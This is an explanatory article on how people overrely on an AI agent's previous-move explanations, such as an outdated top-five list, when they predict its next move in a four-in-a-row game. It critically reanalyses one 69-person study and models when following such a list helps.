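# Overreliance on explanations when people predict an AI agent's next move

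## What does it mean to rely too much on an explanation when predicting an AI agent?

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to help people understand why an AI system produced a particular output. Much of the work concerns systems that give a single answer, such as a diagnosis or a label for an image. Other systems make a series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next one. Researchers who study such a system often have a person watch it and then predict what it will do next. An explanation of the system's last choice can improve the person's prediction, but it can also make it worse.

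In a typical case, a viewer watches an AI program play a board game. After each of the program's moves, a panel shows the five moves the program had ranked highest, with its estimate of how good each one was. The opponent then moves, and the viewer has to predict the program's reply. The panel is still on the screen, so the viewer picks a move from it. But the opponent's move has changed the position, and the program plays a move that was not among the five.

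Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) reported this pattern in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* and called it "a nuanced case of overreliance". Their evidence comes from one laboratory study with 69 participants, most of them students at the same university. That is enough to take the hazard seriously, but not to estimate how common the mistake is among people in general.

### The game and its terms

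In this literature, an *agent* is an AI system that chooses a series of actions. Hamid and colleagues used Agent Blue, which plays an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe against Agent Red. The board has nine columns and four rows, and Blue wins by getting four pieces in a row. Before each move, a neural network takes in the current board and estimates the chances that Blue will win, lose or draw if it plays in each of the 36 squares.

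The *score* of a square is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. If the network gives a square a 55% chance of a win, 30% of a loss and 15% of a draw, its score is 0.25. Scores run from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Blue uses these scores to choose its moves, though it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring square.

An *explanation* is whatever the interface shows the user about why the agent acted as it did, such as a chart of all 36 scores, a written account, or the *top-five list* from the opening example. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explanations, which concern a particular decision, from global ones, which concern how the whole system works. A top-five list is local because it covers one move in one position.

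*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines a *mental model* as "a user's understanding of the AI system". Someone who has concluded that Blue usually plays one of the squares it scores highest has a mental model of Blue, though a limited one. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that work on cooperative games divides such models into what the agent knows, how it behaves locally and how it behaves globally. A viewer can understand one of these well and another poorly, for example by knowing that Blue follows its scores but having no idea which square will score highest next.

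In a *prediction task*, a participant says what the agent will do before seeing it act. In the board game, the participant names a square.

### The explanation is one move behind

At decision t, the network scores the board and the agent moves. The interface then displays the five squares that scored highest. After the opponent replies, the viewer predicts the agent's next square with the list for decision t still in view. The agent then makes decision t+1, for which the network scores the new board afresh, and the new scores may not resemble the old ones.

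A made-up position shows how much the scores can change. Suppose Red holds H1 and H2, and Blue's five best squares are D2, E2, B2, D3 and C3, which all help a row Blue is building in the middle of the board. Blue plays D2, and Red answers with H3. Column H has only four squares, so Red now threatens to win at H4. Blue has no winning move of its own, so it has to take H4. One move earlier, H4 wasn't among Blue's five best squares, and E2 might have scored 0.30. In the new position E2 might score −0.60, because playing it lets Red win.

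The list is still a correct record of decision t, but it is now an *outdated list*, meaning a ranking that was right for an earlier position and no longer contains good candidates for the present one. Blue can't play D2 again because its own piece is already there. If Red had played somewhere harmless, E2 might well have remained Blue's best square, and the same list would then have led to the correct prediction.

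Prediction tasks outside games often lack this gap. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), for example, describes a task in which people predict whether a classifier will label an input as forged or authentic, and they can open an explanation for that same input. This would make little sense with a top-five list, because the agent's scores for the coming move would more or less reveal the answer. An interface that tests prediction therefore has to withhold them. In Koujalgi and colleagues' set-up, participants could see everything about the agent's earlier moves, including explanations, but nothing about the next move until they had submitted a prediction. The task therefore limits viewers to information about past moves, though a designer can change which information they see and how prominently it appears.

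### How wrong is a wrong prediction?

With 36 squares on the board, marking each prediction right or wrong throws away a lot. A viewer who named the agent's second choice understood more than one who named a hopeless corner. Hamid and colleagues therefore use the agent's own scores to measure how far off a prediction was:

*prediction error = |V(move made) − V(move predicted)|*

Here V is the agent's score for a move, and lower is better. Both scores must come from decision t+1, the one the viewer is predicting. The numbers on the top-five list come from decision t and are not used in the calculation. In the invented position, if H4 scores −0.05 when Blue plays it, a viewer who predicted E2 has an error of |−0.05 − (−0.60)| = 0.55, even though E2 scored 0.30 on the list.

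Real errors can be much smaller. Koujalgi and colleagues report scores from an agent playing the same game. At one decision, its best square scored 0.2118 and its second best 0.2009. At another, the scores were 0.2438 and 0.2011. Someone who predicted the second-best square both times would have errors of 0.0109 and 0.0427. Marking predictions only as right or wrong would count these errors equally, but the second is about four times as large because the agent's preference was much clearer there.

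An error of zero doesn't always mean that the viewer named the right square, because another square with the same score also gives zero. V is the agent's own estimate, which may be wrong. If Blue misjudges a position and plays a poor move, a viewer who named the objectively stronger move still gets an error, as they should, because the task was to predict Blue's move. A later section compares other scoring methods.

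### Wrong advice, false explanations and stale ones

Most research on *overreliance* is about advice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the common definition, which is adopting a system's output when it is wrong or delegating to the system when one shouldn't. They treat overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling of trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the term means failing to correct an incorrect AI prediction. The opposite failure, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice. In a board game, a player overrelies in the same way as the doctor by asking Blue where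 to move, getting a bad square, and playing it. The player has accepted a false claim about the world, in this case the board.

People can also believe a false explanation, even when the output was fine. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier work which found that users who receive long written explanations tend to believe the plausible-sounding ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. For example, a written explanation might attribute Blue's last move to a need to block Red, when the network rated the square highly for some unrelated reason. Even if the move was excellent, a viewer who believes this explanation will misunderstand how Blue works.

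Overreliance here means treating an accurate record of decision t as a forecast of decision t+1. A viewer who predicts from an outdated list makes this mistake even though the list reports the scores accurately, the agent may have played well, and nobody has advised the viewer to do anything. This is what Hamid and colleagues meant by "nuanced". In their view, participants were right to rely on the explanations to understand how the agent works, but relying on them to predict its next move was not generally appropriate.

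The viewer with the outdated list needs to check whether the position still resembles the one the list describes. Checking the numbers on the list is the natural defence against a false explanation, but it would not help this viewer, because every number would be correct.

Overreliance here means following an AI system's output or explanation when doing so makes the person's answer worse. This is broader than the usual definition, which doesn't quite fit this case because it requires the system's output to be wrong. One wrong prediction can't establish overreliance, since a viewer who predicts E2 with the list in view might have predicted it without the list, simply because the square extends Blue's row. Establishing overreliance requires comparing people who saw the list with similar people who didn't, and even then the result applies to the groups, not to any one viewer.

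Correct predictions are ambiguous too. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system will perform well while merely complying. Following earlier work, they use "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Similarly, if a viewer copies from the top-five list every time, the predictions will look good as long as the game doesn't change course, but they won't show whether the viewer would notice if it did.

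*Anchoring* is the tendency to keep a judgment too close to the first value or option a person saw. A viewer who starts from E2 because it was high on the list, considers B2 and D3, and never looks at column H fits this pattern. But anchoring is only a proposed cause of overreliance, and a hurried viewer could give the same answer without it. A later section discusses the possible causes.

### Why researchers ask for predictions at all

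Hoffman and colleagues list questions that can prompt someone to seek an explanation. They separate "What did it just do?", where the goal is to understand how the system made a particular decision, from "What will it do next?", where the goal is trust based on being able to observe and predict the system. A top-five list answers the first question, but people doing the prediction task have to answer the second.

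Researchers ask people to predict a system's behavior because a good mental model should let them do more than describe the system. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), such a model helps a user interpret, predict and mentally simulate a system, and know its limits. Koujalgi and colleagues describe users who "execute" their mental models to work out what the system will do, including in situations they haven't met before. A prediction task tests whether users can do this, which a questionnaire may not capture. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) distinguish a user's demonstrated ability to predict a system in an unseen situation from the user's feeling of being able to. Researchers still use prediction tasks to study agents. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, participants predicted an agent's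 next action before and after reading an explanation.

Hoffman and colleagues call the prediction task a "quick window" into a mental model, and recommend that participants also rate their confidence and give their reasons. *How to Answer Why* (2020) notes that a count of correct predictions alone doesn't reveal which error in the mental model caused the wrong ones. The viewer who said E2 may have misunderstood Blue, overlooked Red's threat, or copied from the list. A correct answer reveals little more, because anyone who knows tic-tac-toe can see that H4 needs blocking without knowing anything about Blue in particular.

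Whether a user needs to predict an agent outside the laboratory depends on the user's goal. Hamid and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. A buyer may need to predict whether and when it will brake for a pedestrian who steps into the road, but may not care which route it picks. They argue that researchers should judge an explanation by people's predictions only if the explanation is meant to support prediction. Their own participants had to understand and describe the agent, and they suggest that predictions may not be a particularly relevant measure for that purpose. Predictions would have been more relevant if the participants had been deciding whether to let the agent play future games for them.

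People most clearly need to predict an agent's next move when they have to step in before it makes a mistake. Koujalgi and colleagues mention a "Guide" role from earlier research, in which the human intervenes only when the AI's confidence drops. That works if the agent's confidence drops before its mistakes. If the agent is confident in a wrong move, the human gets no such warning, and an explanation of the move comes too late to prevent it. The human then has only a forecast to act on, and if that forecast is based on an explanation of the agent's previous decision, it may be wrong when the situation has changed most.

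## What happened when people were shown an agent's five top-ranked moves?

Hamid and colleagues wanted to know whether a redesign aimed at a wider range of users would help people understand a game-playing agent. They didn't set out to study overreliance. The top-five list was one of 13 changes in the redesign. Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) first circulated the study as *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach*, and reported in the abstract, "to our surprise", that the changes did not improve predictions. In a later version, *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, they wrote that people's ability to predict the agent "appeared to get worse", and pointed to the list as a likely reason. The version published in *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems* in 2026 has the same main figures.

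That reason needs checking, because the experiment compared two whole interfaces and the list was only one of the differences between them.

### How the list came to be on the screen

The interface belonged to five computer scientists at a large US university, whom the researchers called Team Game. The team was working on explanations for agents that make a series of decisions. It reviewed its design with GenderMag, a method for finding software features that shut out people who approach problems in particular ways. Reviewers take the role of an invented user and go through a task step by step, asking whether that user would know what to do and would see that the action had worked.

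Team Game's invented user was Abi, who avoids risk, is less confident with computers than other people are, and likes to gather a lot of information before acting. Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025) explain in *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* that these traits differ statistically between women and men, so a design that fails Abi tends to fail more women than men.

The review took about 13 hours over five weeks and led to 15 proposed changes, of which Hamid and colleagues built 13. The team worried that users like Abi "may not be sure how to reason with" the scores in the charts, so it added the top-five list.

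### What each group could see

Both versions had the board on the left and three charts on the right. The charts showed only Agent Blue's scores, so participants had no explanation of Agent Red's moves.

- *Scores Best-to-Worst* plotted all 36 scores from Blue's latest decision as small rectangles, in a line that fell from the best square on the left to the worst on the right. Scores from earlier decisions stayed on the chart in paler colours.
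- *Scores Through Time* had one column for each of Blue's decisions, with all 36 scores in it, so that users could follow how the spread of scores changed during the game.
- *Scores On-the-Board* gave every square its own miniature chart of past scores, laid out in the shape of the board.

People using the original version could therefore find Blue's five highest-scoring squares by hovering over the five leftmost rectangles in the Best-to-Worst chart and watching which squares lit up on the board. They could only estimate each score from the height of its rectangle. The revised version always showed the five squares, with their scores and their chances of winning, losing and drawing printed as numbers.

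So both groups had a ranking, and the list mainly made the top of it more prominent and precise. This makes the study a weaker test of rankings in general than it may first appear.

The team made 12 other changes. They added starting instructions, an information button for each chart, a legend, and messages announcing the start and end of each game. They also made the labels clearer, marked the buttons better and changed the colours. The revised version had a log of every move beside the top-five list, and a drop-down summary of earlier games. Users could now hover over a rectangle in any of the three charts to read the exact chances of a win, loss or draw. Arrows pointed at the newest scores for a few seconds after each move. The team also changed what lit up when users hovered over a chart and added a title bar with the words "Spot the Broken AI", and these two changes may matter for the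 results.

### The people and their task

Hamid and colleagues recruited participants through flyers and mailing lists at their university and excluded anyone who had taken a course in AI. Of the 69 participants, 36 were women and 28 were men, and 55 were in their twenties or thirties. Thirty-four used the original version and 35 used the revised one.

Each session lasted two hours and began with a questionnaire, a 25-minute tutorial and the first three moves of a practice game. Participants then watched three games between Blue and Red. Before Blue moved, they named the square they expected it to take, gave their reasons and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. After the move, they looked at the explanations and wrote down any flaw they saw in the agent's reasoning and anything they would change. They answered further questions after each game. There were 17 predictions in all, and none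 affected the play.

### The revised group described the agent better

To measure understanding, the researchers sorted participants' written statements about the game and the agent into 35 types. The agent's creator chose ten of these for the concept score and set a range of weights for them. Under the weights the researchers settled on, participants earned 15 points for writing that Blue doesn't consider its opponent's moves, 11 for noticing that Blue had missed a chance to win or block, and 2 for writing that Blue picks high-scoring squares. They lost 5 points for writing that Blue acts at random and 15 for writing that it learns. The exact weights made little difference. The researchers tried four sets, and nine of the ten top scorers under the first were also in the top ten under the other three.

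The revised group averaged 129.06 points and the original group 109.12. Making each of the correct statements once would earn only 52 points, so the totals must count repeated statements. A participant could therefore score higher by writing more, without any better understanding.

The p-value for this gap was .0489, just under the usual threshold of .05. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two versions made no difference. Hamid and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which counts only gaps in the expected direction and so halves the p-value. They justified this by noting that earlier studies of GenderMag had all found improvements. A two-tailed test, which counts gaps in either direction, would give about .098.

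This matters for the comparison with predictions, where the revised group did worse (p = .0889, two-sided test). By the same standard, the evidence that the redesign improved understanding is about as strong as the evidence that it harmed prediction. Neither result reaches the usual threshold, so there is little reason to treat the improvement as better established than the harm.

Three kinds of statement account for much of the gain in understanding. Compared with the original group, the revised group had about 4.6 times the odds of writing that Blue ignores its opponent's moves, about 4 times the odds of writing that Blue picks high-scoring squares, and only about a quarter of the odds of calling Blue random or illogical.

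The list could have helped with the second and third of these, since it showed Blue's choice next to the numbers behind it. One participant credited the list directly, writing "it is clear that X was trying to place moves based on top score" (X was Blue's symbol). But only 12 of the 35 people in the revised group mentioned the list in their answers about the explanations, while 26 mentioned a less conspicuous change, which gave exact values on hovering. The list may well have contributed less to understanding than that change did.

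Hamid and colleagues also compared people within the revised group. The 27 who mentioned at least one of these two changes averaged 143.67 points, and the eight who mentioned neither averaged 79.75 (p = .00029). But the mentions and the points both come from the same participants' writing, and people who wrote at length had more chances to mention a feature and to earn points. The same objection applies to the researchers' finding that people who more often mentioned using the explanations had higher concept scores.

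### Their predictions were slightly worse

The average prediction error was 0.1133 in the original group and 0.1264 in the revised group, about 12% higher. The difference is small on scores that run from −1 to 1.

The gap between the groups also varied from move to move by more than chance would readily explain (p = .0386). The two groups' errors were almost identical on 11 of the 17 moves and visibly different on the other six. Hamid and colleagues picked out those six from a plot of the errors and then looked for reasons for the difference.

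*Loss in Value*, a 2025 workshop paper by Hamid, Dodge and colleagues about the same 69 people, reported that the list helped at three of the six moves, when the game stayed on course (Moves 6 and 8 of Game 2 and Move 7 of Game 3). The list misled people at the other three, when the game had changed course (Moves 9 and 11 of Game 1 and Move 13 of Game 3).

The pattern is less consistent when participants are split by how closely they resembled Abi. At Move 9 of Game 1, both Abi-like participants and the others did worse with the revised version. At Move 11 of that game, only the Abi-like participants did worse with it. At Move 13 of Game 3, the revised version had opposite effects on the two kinds of participants. These comparisons rest on small groups, with 38 Abi-like participants and 31 others spread across two versions, so some of the variation is probably noise. Still, everyone in the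 revised group had the list on screen, and both kinds of participants did worse at only one of the three harmful moves.

The median woman had a lower concept score than the median man in both versions, by 44 points with the original and 24 with the revised one. Yet in the workshop paper, Hamid and colleagues reported that women made significantly smaller prediction errors than men in both versions. The longer paper mentions no significant gender differences in prediction error, perhaps because it compared women with women and men with men. If the workshop result holds, it is a second sign that concept scores and prediction errors measure different abilities.

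### How often did people choose a square from the list?

Hamid and colleagues tested whether people were using the list by checking each prediction against the five squares that had scored highest at Blue's previous decision. A match counted as 1 and a miss as 0. If a participant named several squares and at least one was among the five, the prediction counted as a fraction. The researchers left out the three predictions made before any explanation was on the screen, leaving 14.

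The revised group averaged 3.854 matches and the original group 3.502 (p = .0134). The difference is in the direction the researchers expected and is the most direct evidence that the list influenced people's choices.

The difference is small, though. In the revised group, 27.5% of predictions matched the list, compared with 25% in the original group, which never saw it. The gap is about a third of one prediction per person over the whole session. Some participants in the original group may have found the listed squares in the Best-to-Worst chart, and others probably just looked at the board.

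A difference this small explains only part of the gap in errors, unless the few copied moves produced unusually large errors. Over 17 predictions, people in the revised group accumulated an average of about 0.22 more error than people in the original group. If the extra matches caused all of it, each one would have to add about 0.63 to the error, five times the average error. Some of the extra matches also came on moves where the list helped.

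### How many independent observations were there?

Another question is whether the statistical tests accounted for the fact that one person's predictions tend to resemble each other. Someone who reads the board well will usually do so throughout. The 69 participants could make 1,173 predictions in total, but a comparison of two groups is still based on only 69 people.

A test that accounts for this compares the gap between the groups with the variation between people. It would have about 67 degrees of freedom, which reflect how much independent information the test has for estimating chance variation. Hamid and colleagues reported 997 degrees of freedom for the gap in prediction errors and 801 for the gap in matches with the list. Both are much closer to the number of predictions than to the number of people, so the tests may have treated one person's predictions as though they came from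 different people.

Using 67 instead of the larger numbers would barely change the p-values if everything else stayed the same. The p-value for errors would rise from .0889 to about .093, and the p-value for matches from .0134 to about .016. The test statistic is a bigger worry, because if some people predict consistently better than others, or pick listed squares consistently more often, the tests allowed for too little variation and the true p-values are higher.

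The degrees of freedom could be this high without a mistake in the analysis. Hamid and colleagues describe their method as a mixed-design analysis of variance, which handles repeated measurements from the same person, and some statistical software reports degrees of freedom this high when participants' averages hardly differ. The finding that the gap varied from move to move doesn't have this problem, because a test of that kind should have about a thousand degrees of freedom in a study of this size. Reanalysing the individual predictions would settle whether there was a mistake.

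The way participants were assigned to groups adds to the uncertainty. They signed up for sessions at times when they were free, and Hamid and colleagues then assigned each of the 17 sessions, with two to six people in each, to one version or the other. Participants worked alone and didn't interact, but those in the same session sat through the same tutorial and had all been free at the same hour. If sessions differed in ways that affected the results, the 69 participants provide fewer than 69 independent observations.

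### A move where the list helped

Before Move 6 of Game 2, the list in the revised version included the square G2. Participants in the revised group were about 9% more likely than the original group to predict G2. G2 was still one of Blue's better options when Blue moved, so people who chose it had small errors.

The example shows how the list could help, but it is based on a small difference. That difference is about three people in a group of 35 if "9%" means nine percentage points, and fewer if it means 9% more than the original group's rate.

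### A move where the list misled

At Move 9 of Game 1, Blue took F3. Red had changed the position since Blue's previous decision, and F3 was not among the five squares on the list. Hamid and colleagues counted how many people in each group predicted F3 and how many predicted a listed square. Subtracting both counts from the group's total gives the number who did neither, which may include people who left the answer blank.

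| Prediction for Game 1, Move 9 | Original version (34 people) | Revised version (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| F3, the correct square | 20 (59%) | 8 (23%) |
| A square on the outdated list | 5 (15%) | 10 (29%) |
| Anything else | 9 (26%) | 17 (49%) |

More than half of the original group got the move right, but fewer than a quarter of the revised group did. Hamid and colleagues suggest that people in the revised group followed the list when they should have looked at the board.

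The counts only partly support that account. The share of correct answers was about 36 percentage points lower in the revised group, but the share of people choosing a listed square was only about 14 points higher. The other 22 points are in the bottom row. Even if all the additional people who chose a listed square would otherwise have said F3, they would account for less than half of the drop in correct answers.

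The difference in list-following at this move, ten people against five, could also be chance. A chi-squared test, which checks whether counts differ by more than random variation would produce, gives a p-value of about .16. The same test gives about .002 for the correct answers. That is much stronger evidence, though somewhat weaker because Hamid and colleagues singled out this move after seeing the data for all 17.

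These counts are hard to reconcile with one claim in the workshop paper. Hamid and colleagues argued there that simply marking predictions right or wrong would have hidden most of the differences between the groups, and that the only exception was the last prediction of Game 3. But 20 correct answers against eight is a very large difference in right-or-wrong terms, and it occurred in Game 1. The discrepancy matters because much of the case for overreliance rests on this one move.

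### Other reasons people may have missed F3

The list could have done harm even if no one copied it. A participant might study the five squares, reject them all and then have less attention left for the rest of the board. Such participants would be in the bottom row of the table, but the list would still have affected them, though less directly than if they had followed it.

The most interesting explanation that doesn't involve the list is what people in the revised group had learned about Blue. Hamid and colleagues noted that predicting F3 meant considering how Blue could block its opponent. But people in the revised group were much more likely to write that Blue takes no account of its opponent. One wrote that the agent "didn't seem to account for the moves made by red". Someone who believed this would have had little reason to expect a block.

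The scoring rubric counts that belief as correct and gives it the highest reward of any statement. The belief may be a fair description of how Blue generally works, but the network's input includes Red's pieces, so the network can still give a high score to a square that happens to block Red. The same belief could therefore have earned a participant points for understanding and made their prediction at Move 9 less accurate. If so, it would explain both the better concept scores and the worse predictions with the revised version, and people would have gone wrong by trusting a general rule about the agent too much.

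This is only a possibility, because move 9 was Blue's fifth move of the first game and participants may have formed the belief later. Comparing the two groups would show whether people who wrote that statement were more likely to miss F3 than those who didn't.

The title bar, which read "Spot the Broken AI", could have worked in a similar way. It may have led people to expect mistakes and so made them less inclined to predict a sensible block. It might also have encouraged them to look for flaws, which earn points in the concept score.

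The change to the charts is another possible explanation. According to Hamid and colleagues, predicting F3 also required people to compare Blue's scores over its previous four moves. In the original version, hovering over a rectangle in the Best-to-Worst chart highlighted the scores that the same square had received at earlier decisions. In the revised version, it highlighted only the rectangle from the latest decision. The other two charts still showed the history, but people had lost one convenient way to compare the scores.

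Hamid and colleagues tested the 13 changes together, so their data can't separate the effect of the list from any of these explanations. That would require comparing two versions that differed only in whether they showed the list.

### Noise in the agent and missing click records

After the sessions, Hamid and colleagues discovered that Blue's noise setting, which affected how predictable the agent's behaviour was, had not been the same in all three games. They wrote in the first version of the paper that the noise differed between each game, but in the later version that Game 2 differed from the other two. The agent's creator thought the differences had little effect on its behaviour, but the researchers discarded participants' answers to a final question about the agent's method because people might have been describing more than one agent.

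Two of the three moves where the list helped were in Game 2, and none of the moves where it hurt were, so part of the apparent difference between stable and changed positions could be a difference between games. The third move where the list helped was move 7 of Game 3.

The researchers also kept no record of what participants clicked or hovered over. They judged use of the explanations by how often participants mentioned them in writing, which averaged 18.8 times in the revised group and 15.26 in the original one. So when someone in the revised group predicted a listed square, the match alone doesn't show whether they took it from the list, found it in a chart or worked it out from the board. It is also unclear how many people in the original group hovered over the leftmost rectangles and saw the same five squares.

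## When does the ranking for the last move help predict the next one?

Blue moves and Red replies between the top-five list and the choice the viewer has to predict. Blue normally takes the square at the top of the list, which leaves four candidates, and Red may take another. Whether the remaining squares are still good moves depends on the game and the agent, so it makes sense to establish that before asking why people follow the list.

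### Three positions on a small board

This example uses invented positions and scores on a board with six columns, A to F, and four rows, where four in a row still wins. Blue holds A3 and C2, and Red holds F1 and F2. Blue's list ranks D2 first (0.32) and B2 second (0.31), followed by D3, C3 and E2. Blue plays D2, which gives it two neighbouring squares in row 2.

Suppose Red answers in the corner at A1, which threatens nothing. Blue's best move is now B2, because it makes three in a row with A2 and E2 both empty, and Red can fill only one of them. B2 was second on the list, so the list still points to the right square.

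If Red answers F3 instead, Blue has to block at F4, which wasn't on the list. B2 would still make three in a row, but Red would win before Blue could add the fourth. A viewer who names B2 after this reply has a large prediction error, even though they read the same list in the same way as a viewer who correctly named B2 after the quiet reply.

Blue's own move can change the position just as much. In another position, Blue holds A4, C3 and D3, while Red holds E1, E2 and E4 and is about to win at E3. In Blue's list, E3 scores 0.90 and every other square scores close to −0.90, because any other move loses at once. Blue blocks at E3, which also completes three in a row, with B3 and F3 both empty. Red fills F3, and Blue wins at B3. In the list for Blue's previous move, B3 scored about −0.90 and might have ranked fifteenth.

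That list was almost useless for predicting the next move even when it first appeared. When all moves but one lose, tiny differences between very bad scores decide which squares come second to fifth. A viewer could spot this from the large drop between the first two scores, but couldn't use the scores to anticipate a reply like F3, because the network produces them before Red moves.

Viewers may not need a list to foresee an immediate win. Koujalgi and colleagues used the same game without a top-five list, and about nine in ten of their 86 participants predicted the winning move. Moves that made three in a row were much harder to predict. At each of two such moves, only three participants named the exact square. But many of the wrong answers were still good moves. At one of the two, 61.6% of participants chose a square that the agent had ranked near the top.

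### Why a ranking survives a quiet reply

Programmers of game-playing software have a similar problem with old scores. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program simulates many games from a position and records which moves tend to lead to wins. It has few results for a position it has just reached, so some programs credit a move with the results of every simulated game that included it, even if the move came much later.

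The best-known version is RAVE, short for rapid action value estimation. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), RAVE uses the borrowed values at first and drops them once the search has enough results for the position itself. *Split Moves for Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2021) explains that RAVE drops them because they don't distinguish between the situations in which a move was played.

Borrowing works better in some games than in others. According to *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), it suits any domain where a player can often make the same moves in a different order. In the quiet position above, Blue wants both D2 and B2 and has little preference about which comes first, so the runner-up at one decision is a natural choice at the next. Red's threat at F4 makes the order matter. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) contrasts Go, where the value of some moves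 doesn't strictly depend on the position, with real-time strategy games, where any movement of nearby units can make an old value misleading.

A game of four in a row probably shifts from one kind to the other as the board fills and threats become more common. The results from Hamid and colleagues fit this idea, since the list helped at moves 6, 7 and 8 and hurt at moves 9, 11 and 13. But chance alone would put the three helpful moves before the three harmful ones one time in 20, and that figure doesn't account for how the researchers picked the six moves.

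### When does following the list pay?

Let *q* be the chance that the old list still holds good candidates. Let *e1* be the viewer's average prediction error from following the list when it does, and *e2* the average error from following it when it doesn't. Finally, let *e0* be the average error the viewer would make by ignoring the list and studying the board. Following the list pays when

*q·e1 + (1 − q)·e2 < e0*

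As long as e2 is larger than e1, this is the same as

*q > (e2 − e0) / (e2 − e1)*

With invented values of e1 = 0.02, e2 = 0.70 and e0 = 0.12, q has to be above 0.58/0.68, or about 0.85. A list that holds good candidates four times out of five would still make this viewer's predictions worse on average, because the large loss from one bad list outweighs the small gains from several good ones.

The threshold falls as the viewer's own reasoning gets worse:

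| Error of the viewer's own reasoning (e0) | Following the list pays if q is above |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96% |
| 0.12 | 85% |
| 0.30 | 59% |
| 0.50 | 29% |

A novice who can't read the board might therefore predict better by following a list that would make a good player's predictions worse. The participants in these studies could read the board, since most people know tic-tac-toe. In the experiment by Hamid and colleagues, the group that had the charts but not the list had an average error of 0.1133. Koujalgi and colleagues had a group with no explanations, and its average errors on four predictions ranged from 0.021 to 0.100. With errors that small, and with e1 and e2 as above, the list would have to be right at least 88% of the time to be worth following.

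The result is also sensitive to e2, which I set high on purpose in the sense that a missed block costs a lot.

A value of 0.30 would lower the threshold for the same viewer from 85% to 64%. Researchers would need participants only to measure e0. They could replace the other guesses with measurements by checking, for every pair of successive decisions, how the squares left on the old list score in the new position.

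### Knowing when to ignore it

The calculation compares a viewer who always follows the list with one who never does. A viewer who can tell quiet positions from changed ones does better than both. If the list holds good candidates 80% of the time and the other values stay as before, always following it gives an average error of 0.156, and always ignoring it gives 0.12. Following it only in quiet positions gives 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.12, or 0.04.

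This assumes the viewer reasons equally well in both kinds of position. If the viewer's own error were 0.30 in changed positions and 0.075 in quiet ones, it would still average 0.12, and switching would give an error of 0.076.

A viewer can benefit from the list even if they sometimes misjudge when to use it. Someone who needlessly ignores it in a tenth of quiet positions still does better than someone who always ignores it, provided they notice more than about 38% of the changed positions. Below that, they would do better by always ignoring the list.

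People could spot the threats in the examples above by asking whether Blue could win immediately and whether Red would win if Blue skipped its turn. These questions wouldn't reveal slower changes, such as a Red move that closes off the row Blue was building.

It is unclear how well people make this distinction. Hamid and colleagues didn't ask participants whether the position had changed. They found weak evidence that the rate at which participants chose listed squares varied from move to move (p = .0818), but this could be because the listed squares looked better on some boards than on others.

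Their counts for Move 9 of Game 1 also hint that the list may have made people slower to notice that the position had changed. On that move, the group without the list chose the listed squares less often than usual, 15% of the time against an average of 25%. The group with the list chose them about as often as usual, 29% against 27.5%. But the drop in the first group amounts to only three or four people.

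### Other conditions that shift the balance

Few of the conditions that should matter have had a direct test with people.

| Condition | Effect on predictions from an old list | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's reply | The list helps after a quiet reply and misleads after a threat | One study of 69 people, at six moves the researchers picked afterwards |
| The viewer's skill | Weaker players gain more from the list | Calculation only |
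| Near-ties between moves | A wrong choice costs little | Calculation from agents' scores |
| Randomness in the agent | Predictions become less certain with or without the list | Reasoning only; the noise setting varied by accident in the 69-person study |
| Number of options | Five candidates cover less of a large board | Calculation only |
| Length of the list | A longer list omits the right answer less often but narrows the choice less | Data from people labelling images with up-to-date lists |
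| Time between updates | More can change before the next decision | Theory and simulations without people |

A small change on the board can reorder squares with almost equal scores, but this does little harm if the measure is prediction error. Widely spaced scores are harder to reorder, though a wrong choice then produces a larger error. Koujalgi and colleagues also analysed a game called Four Towers, in which the agent chooses one of four regions to attack. At one decision it expected 31, −28, −284 and −313 points from the four options. A viewer who predicted the second-best option would be off by 59 points, and one who predicted the third would be off by 315.

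If Blue randomly plays its third choice instead of its top square, the top square stays empty and may well be the best move next time, so the list keeps its strongest candidate. But the viewer also has to allow for Blue making another random choice.

The number of options determines how much a list of five can cover. In Four Towers, the list would cover every option, so it could never leave out the right answer, although its order could still be out of date. On the 36-square board with six pieces down, the four remaining candidates cover about 13% of the empty squares.

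A longer list would cover more, and there is evidence on how that affects people's answers. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies shortlists of labels for noisy images. One of its datasets contains 194,407 answers from 2,751 participants, who had to pick a label from a shortlist that a classifier had chosen from 16 options. The researchers count a shortlist as harmful when someone who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the list. Under their main assumption, this happens exactly when the person would have been right alone and the shortlist omits the correct label.

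They estimated that any list shorter than the full 16 labels did some harm, though longer lists did less. The length with the best average accuracy still harmed more than 1% of answers, so a designer can't choose the length on accuracy alone.

Unlike the shortlists, the top-five list can be ignored, so a missing square doesn't force viewers into a mistake. But the top-five list is more likely to leave out the right answer because it describes an earlier position, while the shortlists described the image in front of the participant.

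### How quickly does an explanation go out of date?

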